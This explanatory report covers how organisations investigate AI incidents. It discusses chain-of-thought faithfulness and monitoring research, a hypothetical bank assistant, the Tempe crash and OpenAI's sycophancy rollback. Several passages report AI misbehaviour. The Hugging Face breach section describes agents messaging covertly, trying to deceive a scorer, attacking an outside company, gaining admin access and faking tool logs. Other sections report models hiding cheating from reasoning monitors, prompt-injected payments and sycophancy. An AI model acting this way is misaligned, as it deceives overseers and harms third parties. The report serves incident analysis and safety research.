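How developers train these models also matters. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If the score depends only on the final answer, training puts little pressure on the reasoning to look good. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack" while misbehaving, or "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to" after a prompt injection. In an early comparison, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1, which had this kind of training, described the influence of a cue in its prompt 59% of the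 time, compared with 7% for an ordinary DeepSeek model.

The written reasoning may still be incomplete. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a model could write harmless-looking steps while doing the important part of the calculation in its activations.

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) tested how much a model's written steps affect its answer. They took questions that a small model, Gemma-2-9B, had answered correctly, altered one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and had the model continue. The altered step led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of runs on school mathematics, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. They had altered numbers in the mathematics and inserted false statements elsewhere, which could have explained the difference, but altering numbers in difficult arithmetic problems led to a wrong answer in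 64.5% of runs.

This supports the idea that models depend more on their written reasoning when a task is hard. Jia and Mu also conclude that the reasoning carries no signal on easy tasks, which goes too far because a model that recovers from a planted error may still have used the correct steps before it. They tested only three small models, and errors spread less in the one trained specifically for reasoning.

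### The hint experiments

The best-known evidence against relying on written reasoning comes from an experiment that Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2025. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated it with 12 models whose weights are public. His version has four steps:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question, and the researcher records its choice.
2. The model answers the same question again, this time with a hint that points to a particular wrong option.
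3. If the answer changes to the hinted option, the researcher counts the hint as having influenced the model.
4. A second language model reads the reasoning and judges whether it acknowledges the hint.

There were six kinds of hint. Five presented an option as a Stanford professor's preference, the model's own choice in an earlier conversation, part of the question's metadata, the answer an automated grader expected, or the answer in a key obtained without permission. The sixth placed the hinted option first every time.

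Young reports that in the Anthropic study, when a hint had influenced the model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. When reinforcement learning rewarded models for exploiting hints, they used the hints more but mentioned them in less than 2% of cases.

In Young's study, 10,276 answers changed to the hinted option, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference. For DeepSeek-R1 it was 74.8%, almost twice the figure in the Anthropic study. Young's hints were more explicit, his judge may have applied a looser standard, and the model may have changed between the studies. A second way of classifying the same answers raised the overall rate to 82.6%. These percentages depend heavily on the test,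 so an investigator can't treat any of them as a model's general rate of honesty.

Models acknowledged some types of hint much more often than others. They acknowledged the stolen answer key in 79.4% of cases, the professor's opinion in 53.9%, and their own supposed earlier answer in only 35.5%. The conversation history given to a bank's assistant often includes its own earlier messages, so an old figure might affect a new answer without appearing in the reasoning as a cause.

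Young also searched for keywords connected with each hint and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For one OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Keywords are a crude measure, since a text can mention a professor without attributing the answer to her. Even so, a gap this large suggests that the reply a customer sees is a much poorer record than the reasoning before it.

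#### Objections to the hint test

An answer can change to the hinted option by chance. If 100 answers change to the hinted option and 10 change to each of the other wrong options, about 10 of the 100 would probably have changed without the hint, so the model had no influence to acknowledge in those cases. Young counts every change to the hinted option as influence.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning isn't necessarily unfaithful when it fails to mention a hint, because a model's computation may not translate cleanly into a step-by-step story. The reasoning may be incomplete without being false. This is a fair criticism of the word "unfaithful", but incomplete reasoning is still of little help to an investigator if the missing item caused the failure.

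In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asks whether the reasoning contains enough information to monitor models, even if it omits some influences. METR suggests thinking of the reasoning as a scratchpad for tasks that need memory or planning. A model doesn't need a scratchpad to copy a hinted answer, but it might need one to plan a fraud over several weeks. The hint experiments may therefore be weak evidence about elaborate misconduct. They are more relevant to the bank, because quoting a wrong figure from a document takes hardly any planning.

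Incomplete reasoning also occurs when nobody has planted a hint. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites research in which a model may answer "Yes" to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" It also reports cases in which the reasoning omits important parts of a decision or gives a reader no way to predict what the model will do.

### Influences that arrive through tools

In most hint experiments, the hint is in the user's message, but a deployed assistant also receives information from documents, emails and databases. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether the route matters. They asked 15 models for help with decisions such as a county-board vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and supplied text that revealed the user's political or other preferences. The same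 text arrived either in the user's message or as a tool result. Some texts stated the preference, while others were raw emails or browsing records from which the model had to infer it.

When a preference came from a tool result instead of a user message, all 15 models were less likely to record in their reasoning that they had decided to tailor their answer to it. The share of tests in which the answer followed the preference but the reasoning did not record this decision was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for tool results. Models were also less likely to record the decision when they had to infer the preference.

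The researchers then had another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, look for tailored answers. They measured its performance by AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. With the whole transcript, it scored between 0.71 and 0.73. Access to the reasoning added only 0.010 to 0.019 for preferences in user messages and had no detectable benefit for those that came through tools. A weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, gained slightly from the reasoning in every condition. The conversation and the answer apparently contained most of the evidence that the stronger model could use.

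Instructing the models to name their sources didn't reliably fix the problem. It narrowed the gap between the two routes in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models became worse at recording the influence of user messages.

Gema and colleagues studied preferences, and a model may treat a lending limit differently. But the bank's outdated guide would also reach the model through a search, so the engineers shouldn't rule it out as a cause just because the reasoning doesn't mention it.

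### What shorter reasoning costs

A model generates its reasoning one token at a time, which takes time and computing power, so developers train models to use fewer tokens. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) measured how this training affects the reasoning's value as evidence. They trained three small models with three methods: cutting off reasoning at a fixed length, setting a target length in the prompt, and rewarding answers that were shorter than other attempts at the same problem. Varying the targets gave 15 trained versions.

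To measure faithfulness, they had other models predict how a trained model would answer a similar case, first without its reasoning and then with it. The score was

(accuracy with reasoning − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If the reasoning raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, it removes 30% of the prediction errors (0.09 / 0.30), so the score is 30%.

The score fell in 11 of the 15 versions. In Olmo3-7B, setting a target length shortened the reasoning by around 70% and lowered the score from 38.4% to about 21%. But one version of Qwen3-8B wrote 65% less, and its score rose from 29.8% to 33.1%.

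Most of the loss came from the models' answers becoming less consistent. Before training, Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and almost nobody else. After one version of the training, it predicted diabetes in 91% of runs for these patients, about half of runs for patients with slightly raised glucose, and a quarter of runs for those with normal glucose. The reasoning still presented raised glucose as the main risk factor, but the answers no longer followed it reliably. An investigator would see this from repeated runs but not from a single transcript.

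Monitorability is narrower than faithfulness. It is whether someone who reads the reasoning can detect a particular influence or kind of misbehaviour, and shortening the reasoning mostly preserved it. Lewis-Lim and colleagues added misleading sentences to medical questions, such as a claim that most colleagues favoured a certain answer, and had another model check the reasoning for their influence. For Qwen3-4B, the detection score, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.87 to 0.62 under the tightest length target, but most other versions lost 0.1 or less. Some shortened texts omitted the misleading sentence, while others presented it as support for a medical argument rather than as the reason for the answer. Signs that a model was adapting its answer to please the user remained easy to detect even when the reasoning was up to 70% shorter.

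OpenAI researchers have used the term "monitorability tax" for the extra cost of keeping reasoning readable. In a study of small models, the trade-off varied by model. Olmo3-7B's original reasoning used about 3.3 times as many tokens as the shortened version and was about 17 points more faithful. Qwen3-8B's original reasoning used nearly three times as many tokens as its shortened version but was slightly less faithful. The study trained on mathematics problems and didn't test agents that use tools, so these ratios may not apply to a bank's assistant.

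Training can also affect what the reasoning contains. Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite an OpenAI experiment in which penalising a model for writing about cheating taught it to hide its intent and continue cheating. In another study they cite, a penalty on the number of words did not consistently affect how well the reasoning could be monitored, but some models learned to cheat while reasoning in Chinese. A developer who trains a model to produce presentable reasoning may therefore remove the evidence of a fault without fixing the fault. Korbak and colleagues allow for exceptions, since training the reasoning directly might improve safety enough to outweigh the lost evidence.

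Reinforcement learning doesn't always make reasoning less informative. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) examined reports that monitorability improves early in training on tasks with automatically checkable answers. It found that the improvement occurs only with some training data and that the variety of the data matters, so a developer has to measure the effect for each model.

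Moving some of a model's reasoning out of words can also save computing. Korbak and colleagues warned in 2025 that new designs might let a model take many reasoning steps in its activations without writing any down. Such a model could solve hard problems without the written steps that today's transformers need, so an investigator would lose the best reason to expect the text to contain the model's reasoning.

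### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI reported a fall in monitorability when it released its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over its chain of thought than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's technical documentation as reporting a "substantial decrease". Astra's monitorability was lower than Sol's at most output lengths, so shorter outputs alone can't explain the fall.

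OpenAI's evidence comes largely from tests in which it instructed Astra to avoid detection. These tests are better evidence of what Astra can do than of what it does in ordinary use. OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. But if those flags depend partly on reading the model's reasoning, some of the improvement could be because Astra is harder to monitor.

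OpenAI still monitors Astra and has extended monitoring to all external use that involves tools, which it says takes significant computing power. It concludes that developers need auditing methods that examine more than the chain of thought.

The cause of the decline is uncertain. Fortune (2026) describes a report in The Information that Astra uses recurrent depth, a more efficient design that leaves part of its reasoning outside natural language. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues replied that the report had caused undue alarm and that they had limited the use of this design. OpenAI's safety overview doesn't attribute the decline to recurrent depth.

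### What a transcript can prove

The bank can use the original reasoning as evidence without assuming it is complete. How much other evidence the bank needs depends on the claim.

| Claim | What the transcript supports alone | What else the bank needs |
|---|---|---|
| The wrong limit appeared before the final answer | This is established if the original reasoning contains it | Nothing more |
| The limit came from a particular document | A reference to the document is a good lead | The log of what the search returned |
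| The assistant used the loan calculator | A plan to use it doesn't show that it ran | The tool log, with inputs and results |
| The document caused the error | The reasoning can suggest this | Repeated runs with the document replaced |
| A mistaken step caused the error | The order of the steps is consistent with this | Repeated runs with that step corrected |
| Nothing else influenced the answer | Silence is weak evidence | Tests of each other suspected influence |

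The tool log matters because an assistant may have no information about its own circumstances. Ezell and colleagues describe a customer-service agent that normally looks up a person's order history but gives generic advice when a request limit blocks the lookup. Its reasoning might contain a sensible argument for that advice and no sign of the failed lookup, but the log would show the failure.

If a model's written reasoning doesn't mention a factor, that is only weak evidence that the factor had no influence. Suppose the engineers think there is a 50% chance that an old figure in the conversation influenced the answer, and the reasoning doesn't mention it. If the model acknowledges 70% of real influences and never reports false ones, the probability that the figure influenced the answer falls to about 23%. If the model acknowledges only 25% of real influences, the probability falls only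 to about 43%.

A clear statement in the reasoning is usually better evidence than an omission, especially if the records support it. If the reasoning refers to an instruction on a web page, the log contains the page with that instruction, and a matching payment follows, the bank has strong grounds to block the page and suspend payments, even before it knows whether the payment would have happened without the instruction.

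To test a suspected step, the engineers can adapt Jia and Mu's method. They keep the reasoning up to the mistaken limit, correct the limit and let the model continue, perhaps 100 times. They then let it continue from the uncorrected text the same number of times. If the wrong answer appears in 80 of the uncorrected runs and five of the corrected ones, the written step made a large difference under these conditions. The test requires a system that lets the engineers edit the reasoning. It also requires the original reasoning, because if the model starts again from the beginning, its new reasoning may differ from what preceded the customer's wrong answer.

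## How does partial interpretation help during an incident?

A bank whose assistant is overstating mortgage limits can't wait for a full explanation, because customers keep asking about mortgages while the engineers run their tests. The bank has to decide what to switch off, whom to warn and what to repair using what it knows so far. A partial interpretation helps if it improves one of those decisions.

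### Observing and controlling a system

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) rates an AI system on two properties. Observability is how well people can follow the system's state, the basis for its decisions and the flow of data through it. Controllability is how well they can stop or change its behaviour to limit harm. Responders need observability mainly for detection and analysis, and controllability for containment and recovery.

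| Observable? | Controllable? | The institute's name | What it could mean for the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Ideal | Staff find the outdated document and remove it, and the assistant keeps running |
| Yes | No | Limited control | Staff find the document but have no means of removing it |
| No | Yes | Limited observation | Staff can switch the assistant off but can't tell which part is at fault |
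| No | No | Unmanaged | Customers keep receiving wrong limits, and staff can neither explain nor stop them |

The framework's central point is that responders who can stop a system but can't inspect it tend to shut down more of it than necessary. In one of the institute's examples, a retrieval store turns out to contain personal information that the assistant should not disclose. If staff can't identify and isolate the files containing it, they may have to take the whole system offline.

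Responders to ordinary computer incidents isolate a device, server, network or account. The Japan AI Safety Institute argues that this approach works poorly for AI systems, because models, data and outside services depend on one another so closely that responders may isolate too much or too little. Agents make this harder because they plan, call outside services and update their own memory during a single task. The institute wants operators to record which documents and instructions contributed to each output. It also wants them to be able to switch to another model version, cut off a single data source or run temporarily without the retrieval store. They should have a separate control channel, with higher privileges, that keeps working when the rest of the system malfunctions.

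Observability in this sense is broader than interpretability because it includes records of retrieved documents as well as readings of the model's activations. A bank with good logs could therefore have a fairly observable system even if nobody can interpret the model itself.

The institute calls this a conceptual framework, not a list of best practices. It supports the framework with hypothetical scenarios in which companies that can observe and control their systems do well and the others do badly. These scenarios illustrate the idea, but they aren't evidence that organisations using the framework recover faster. The four combinations also treat each property as present or absent, although both come in degrees. A bank that can only switch its system off and a bank that can remove a single document would both count as having control, but only the second can avoid a broad shutdown. A broad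 shutdown may still be the right decision if the possible harm is severe and nobody knows the cause.

### Decisions from detection to review

During detection, the bank has to find out how many customers the problem affects, because one complaint shows only that one answer was wrong. If staff find an outdated lending document in that conversation, they can search the logs for every other conversation that contained it and contact those customers first. Otherwise, they can recalculate every limit the assistant has quoted since the last date they know it was right. This takes longer, but it also catches errors unrelated to the document.

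During analysis, a partial finding helps engineers decide what to test next and whom to call. If the error persists with a clean retrieval store, the model's developer is a better person to call than the team that maintains the documents. Engineers who have found nothing yet can still list everything that changed shortly before the first error. They should also save the conversation, the retrieved documents, the model version and the settings before anyone alters the system, because nobody can replay a conversation with a document someone has overwritten.

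The bank can contain the harm before it knows the cause by sending every question about loan limits to a human adviser. This works whether the wrong figures come from the document, the model or the loan calculator. A partial finding allows a narrower restriction, such as removing one document while the assistant keeps answering. The evidence doesn't have to be strong if the step causes little disruption and is easy to reverse, but permanently deleting customers' conversation histories would need much better evidence.

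Repair requires more confidence than containment because the bank is about to lift its restrictions. Engineers who think the outdated document caused the errors can replace it, rerun the failed conversations and check that the errors have stopped. They can also investigate why the document was still in the store, since the same lapse may have left other outdated documents there. Engineers with no explanation can restore an earlier version of the whole system or keep the human check on loan limits indefinitely. Either may work, but they won't know which future change might bring the fault back.

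When the bank reviews the incident, a tested explanation lets it add a specific check, such as an alert when a lending document passes its expiry date. It can also tell customers and the regulator which parts of its account it has confirmed by experiment and which it only suspects. If the cause is still unknown, the bank can record when staff noticed the problem, who made each decision and how long containment took, and it can use the failed conversations to test every later version of the assistant.

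### A worked diagnosis

Engineers often have to choose between several causes before they have enough evidence to be sure. They can make their reasoning explicit by giving each cause a probability and revising it after every test. Bayes' rule gives the revised probability:

P(cause | result) = P(cause) × P(result | cause) / P(result).

P(result | cause) is the probability of the test result if that cause is the true one. P(result) is the sum of P(cause) × P(result | cause) over all the causes being considered.

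Suppose the bank updated its model on Monday and the wrong limits appeared on Tuesday. The engineers assign a probability of 0.5 to the update being the cause, 0.3 to wrong or altered documents in the retrieval store, and 0.2 to an injected instruction hidden in text the model reads. They then remove one suspicious document and rerun the failed conversations many times, and the error stops.

The engineers estimate the probability of this result at 0.9 if the store is corrupted. It isn't certain, because a second bad document could have kept the error going. They estimate it at 0.2 if the update is to blame, since the new model may misread this document where the old one read it correctly. They estimate it at 0.3 for an injected instruction, which might be in this document but could equally be in an earlier message or a web page.

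| Possible cause | Probability before the test | Probability of the result given this cause | Product | Probability after the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model update | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Corrupted retrieval store | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| Injected instruction | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| **Total** | **1.0** | | **0.43** | **1.00** |

The store is now the most likely cause, with a probability of about 0.63 (0.27 / 0.43). That is enough to justify isolating the store first, but not to end the investigation, because there is still a 37% chance that something else is responsible. Removing the document stopped the error in the tested conversations, whatever the cause. But if the update is responsible, the model may misread other documents in untested conversations, so the bank should keep human advisers on loan limits for now.

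If the error had continued without the document, the probability that the update caused it would have risen to 0.70, and the probability that the store did would have fallen to 0.05. The sensible next step would then have been to restore the previous model. The test was worth running because its two possible results led to different actions.

A second test could distinguish between the remaining causes. The engineers restore the document and run the same conversations on the previous version of the model, and the error returns. Suppose the probability of this result is 0.05 if the update is the cause, 0.9 if the store is corrupted and 0.8 if there is an injected instruction, regardless of the first result. The probability that the store is corrupted then rises to 0.82, while the probability of an injected instruction becomes 0.16 and that of the update falls to 0.02. The bank can keep the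 new model, but someone still has to search the document for hidden instructions.

The method's inputs are partly guesses, but the engineers can check how much these matter by changing them. With starting probabilities of 0.7 for the update, 0.2 for the store and 0.1 for an injected instruction, the first test would still have made the store the most likely cause, but with a probability of only 0.51. A more serious problem is that the real cause may not be on the list. The three probabilities add up to 1, so any other explanation, such as a faulty loan calculator or two faults at once, starts at zero, and no test result can raise a probability of zero.

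### The 2018 crash in Tempe

Investigators of a fatal crash in Arizona learned a great deal about an AI system from records of its intermediate outputs. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the system's data from the whole trip to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

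The system tracked Herzberg from 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her. "Other" was its label for unknown objects.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and moving along the next lane |
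| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

These changes were so harmful because the system ignored an object's earlier positions whenever it reclassified the object. It used those positions, along with a typical goal for the object's class, such as following a traffic lane, to predict where the object would go. It therefore kept losing the evidence that Herzberg was moving steadily across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

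The system detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Another rule suppressed braking for one second so that the system could check the hazard or the human operator could take over. Uber had introduced this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. After that second, the system could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limit, and it was designed not to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. It sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. The operator, who had been streaming a television show on her phone, took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact.

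This partial interpretation of the records was enough to identify two rules that engineers could change. It didn't explain why the classifier labeled Herzberg a vehicle at one moment and an unknown object at the next, which would have required a study of the classifier itself. Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and to allow hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This is Uber's own claim, and it doesn't show how much any one change contributed, because Uber had changed many things at once.

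Uber's test cars switched off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two sets of radar might interfere with each other. To test whether this contributed to the crash, Volvo simulated it with its system active and varied Herzberg's speed and angle. The car avoided her in 17 of 20 versions and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so it probably overstates how well the system would have performed, but it supports the NTSB's finding that switching the system off removed a layer of protection.

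The investigation also found problems outside the software that even a perfect account of the classifier would not have revealed. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Uber had stopped putting a second operator in each car and rarely reviewed the videos that would have shown inattention.

The Tempe crash suited this kind of analysis because the driving system classified objects, predicted their paths and planned its own movements in separate steps, and recorded the results of each. A system that turns camera images into steering commands with a single network may have no such intermediate results to record. For a language model with tools, the closest equivalents are retrieved documents, tool calls and written reasoning.

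### OpenAI's sycophancy rollback

In 2025, OpenAI resolved an incident before it had worked out the cause. On 24 and 25 April it released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the model became sycophantic. It flattered users, encouraged their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the incident.

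OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how staff responded to a faulty update. They watched early use and user feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new problems. Staff could take both steps without knowing which part of the training had gone wrong, because they needed to know only that the behaviour had come with the update and that the previous version behaved better.

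OpenAI's explanation became more detailed afterwards. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, called the first statement "relatively thin" and quoted its admission that OpenAI had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In its fuller account of 2 May, OpenAI said the update combined several changes, including changes to how the model used memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that reward a model during training. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made this worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

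This hypothesis is plausible, and OpenAI calls it an "early assessment". The rollback is good evidence that the update as a whole caused the change, because the old behaviour returned with the old version. It can't show which part of the update was responsible, since it reversed every part at once. To find out, OpenAI would have to train versions that each leave out one part, and compare them. OpenAI doesn't report such an experiment in its account.

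The partial explanation helped more in preventing a recurrence. OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched anyway. None of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI has since committed to adding such tests and to letting behaviour problems block a launch even when other test results are good. These changes would be sensible whichever reward signal was to blame, because they rest on the well-supported finding that the tests missed the fault.

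### The Hugging Face breach

The breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was much harder to explain. In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which agents must break into prepared software by a specified route and retrieve data as proof. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, which was not part of the test.

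Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done and why. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' original reasoning.

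Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of the agents were mainly looking for information about the scorer, the program that would mark their work, rather than trying to steal the answers to their tasks. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete by the specified route, which the designers of ExploitGym hadn't intended. These agents had already worked out how to produce the required data by other means. But they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way, so they wanted to learn how to deceive it.

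The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI hadn't turned on any transcript checks, so the agents could apparently have received full marks by submitting the answers they already had. A log of the attack alone would have shown which systems the agents entered and what they took, but not this mistaken belief, which appeared in their messages and reasoning.

#### How firm the finding about motives is

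To measure the agents' motives, Wijk and colleagues had AI analysts read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The analysts found that 97 agents were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts, so most had more than one motive. When the analysts had to name a main motive, they chose the scorer for about 60% of the agents and solutions or transcripts for about 30%.

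The investigators didn't have time to check these labels in detail, and they say the two main motives were often hard to tell apart. An agent might want another agent's transcript to copy a solution or to see how the scorer had treated it, so the 60% figure is a rough estimate. The general conclusion is firmer because it doesn't depend on the labels alone. Agents who already had the answers had little reason to steal them, and before the attack, when agents worked together, it was mostly to fool the scorer.

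The investigators also had reason to doubt the AI analysts. The analysts were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. Nearly all the other agents ran on an unreleased research model. Wijk and colleagues found that the analysts often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, and the analyst's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. Another analyst invented differences between two sets of data. The investigators saw no sign that the analysts were lying, but weren't confident they would have noticed. These problems are also a reason for caution about the Japanese institute's longer-term proposal that AI should work out the causes of incidents and contain them by itself.

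The agents had also faked the recorded results of some of their tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts. All the examples the investigators found were small tests, though they couldn't rule out better-hidden fakes. Tool logs are normally more reliable than a model's reasoning as evidence of what a system did, but these agents were trying to falsify the log and showed little sign of trying to change their reasoning. To check the transcripts against the messages, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They estimated that the agents in their transcripts had written well over 95% of the relevant messages.

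The investigators couldn't test the finding by experiment because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model after the incident. With access, they might have given new agents the same impossible tasks, told half of them that nobody would check their transcripts, and seen whether those agents lost interest in the scorer. The explanation therefore depends on what the agents wrote, which is good evidence of their plans but doesn't prove that a different belief would have prevented the attack.

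The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether OpenAI's planned repairs would work. The Decoder reports that, before the investigation began, METR had argued that independent investigators should also examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether a developer's countermeasures address the underlying causes. METR accepted that such a full investigation could take weeks or months. OpenAI can already use the account of the agents' motives to guide some repairs, such as removing impossible tasks and separating the agents properly, but not to work out how to train a model that would stay within the rules when a task is impossible.

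### Are rollback and monitoring enough?

An engineer might object that this explanation is unnecessary, because the operator of a misbehaving system can restore the last version that worked and watch for further trouble. OpenAI did roughly this with GPT-4o and ended the incident within days, while it was still looking for the cause. Investigations take time and skilled staff, and waiting for their results may prolong the harm.

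The objection is right about containment in cases like GPT-4o's. The fault appeared right after an update, users noticed it quickly, and the previous version was available and behaved better. When all of this is true, the operator should roll back first and investigate later.

Many faults don't meet these conditions. In the worked diagnosis, the engineers began with a probability of only 0.5 that the model update had caused the fault. If the cause was a corrupted document, the previous model would have read the same document and given the same wrong limits. After the first test, the probability that the update was the cause had fallen to 0.23, so a rollback would probably have deprived the bank of the new model's benefits without removing the fault. Even a decision to roll back requires a little interpretation, because the operator has to judge that the fault lies in the part they are about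 to restore.

The days before the Hugging Face breach show how a return to a clean state can fail. By 26 June, agents were leaving one another messages in a shared internal software store, and that day one of them gained administrator access to it. Their activity caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI paused some evaluations, worked on the flaw that had given the agents administrator access, and on 6 July switched to a fresh copy of the store, which erased the messages. It allowed experiments to restart on 7 July. Agents were exchanging messages again by the afternoon of 8 July, less than a day after the first new agent in the investigators' data had started.

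Starting with a fresh store had removed the old messages, but new agents could still use the store to communicate, and many of them again had impossible tasks. The episode shows that a reset can leave the conditions for a failure in place. It doesn't show that OpenAI ignored an explanation it already had, because it isn't clear how much OpenAI understood at that point about what the agents had been doing.

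Monitoring has a similar weakness, because somebody has to decide what to watch for. OpenAI monitored GPT-4o before and after release, but its pre-release tests did not measure sycophancy. In Tempe, Uber relied on a human operator to notice hazards and take over, but she looked down towards her phone for 34% of the roughly half hour that the car was moving on public roads. The NTSB describes such distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Monitoring can also come too late, as when the alert in the Uber car sounded only 0.2 seconds before impact.

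A rollback can also make the cause harder to find. The fresh software store at OpenAI erased the agents' earlier messages, and the investigators saw only one transcript from the period before the change. Sealing off the research model was a reasonable precaution, but it ruled out replaying the incident. A bank that restores an earlier version of its assistant should first save a copy of the faulty one, with its documents and settings, where engineers can run it without exposing customers to it.

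## What can be found out when developer and deployer are different organisations?

A bank can save a copy of its faulty assistant only if it has the whole assistant. Usually another company runs the model, and the bank's software sends it questions through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another. The bank then has its instructions, documents and logs, while the developer has the model. If the assistant gives a customer the wrong mortgage limit, either company may lack the evidence needed to explain the error.

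### Three kinds of access

Dehghantanha and Homayoun classify investigations by the evidence an investigator can obtain.

| Access | Evidence | Who typically has it |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | Weights, saved earlier versions, training and fine-tuning data, training settings and logs, as well as deployment records | A developer examining its own model |
| Grey-box | Prompts, system prompts, logs, the retrieval store, records of tool calls and settings | A firm that uses another company's model |
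| Black-box | Inputs, outputs, response times and other visible behaviour | A regulator or an outside response team |

Grey-box access is probably the most common kind in practice, and the kind people most often have when they first detect an incident. The access categories are simplified, since an investigator may have the weights without the training data, or the logs without the system prompt. A bank that uses a hosted model has grey-box access to its own part of the system but often only black-box access to the rest, because the developer may add instructions and filters that the bank can't see. The developer may have all the model's weights but no copy of the bank's lending guide.

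### The financial adviser's assistant

Dehghantanha and Homayoun's hypothetical case of a financial advice firm shows how much access can matter. The firm's assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product and then triggers an unauthorised transaction. The firm, the model's developer and a regulator all investigate.

| | Firm (grey-box) | Developer (white-box) | Regulator (black-box) |
|---|---|---|---|
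| Collection | Logs, prompts, client histories, the retrieval store, tool calls and records of the policy checks | Also the weights, fine-tuning data and training settings | Reported outputs and whatever the firm supplies |
| Preservation | A frozen copy of the store, and records with hashes and timestamps | Signed copies of the weights and fine-tuning data | Transcripts and the version name that the service reported |
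| Analysis | The suspicious document alone doesn't reproduce the steering, and the policy checks ran as configured | Training-data attribution links the steering to poisoned fine-tuning examples | The harmful behaviour is systematic, but its source could be the model or the input |
| Confidence | Medium | High | Low |

A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file. Changing the file changes the hash, so a hash recorded on the day of the incident can later show that nobody has tampered with the evidence. The regulator can't inspect the original model, so it works with a surrogate, a substitute model that imitates the original's behaviour. It later learns that the developer has already updated the original.

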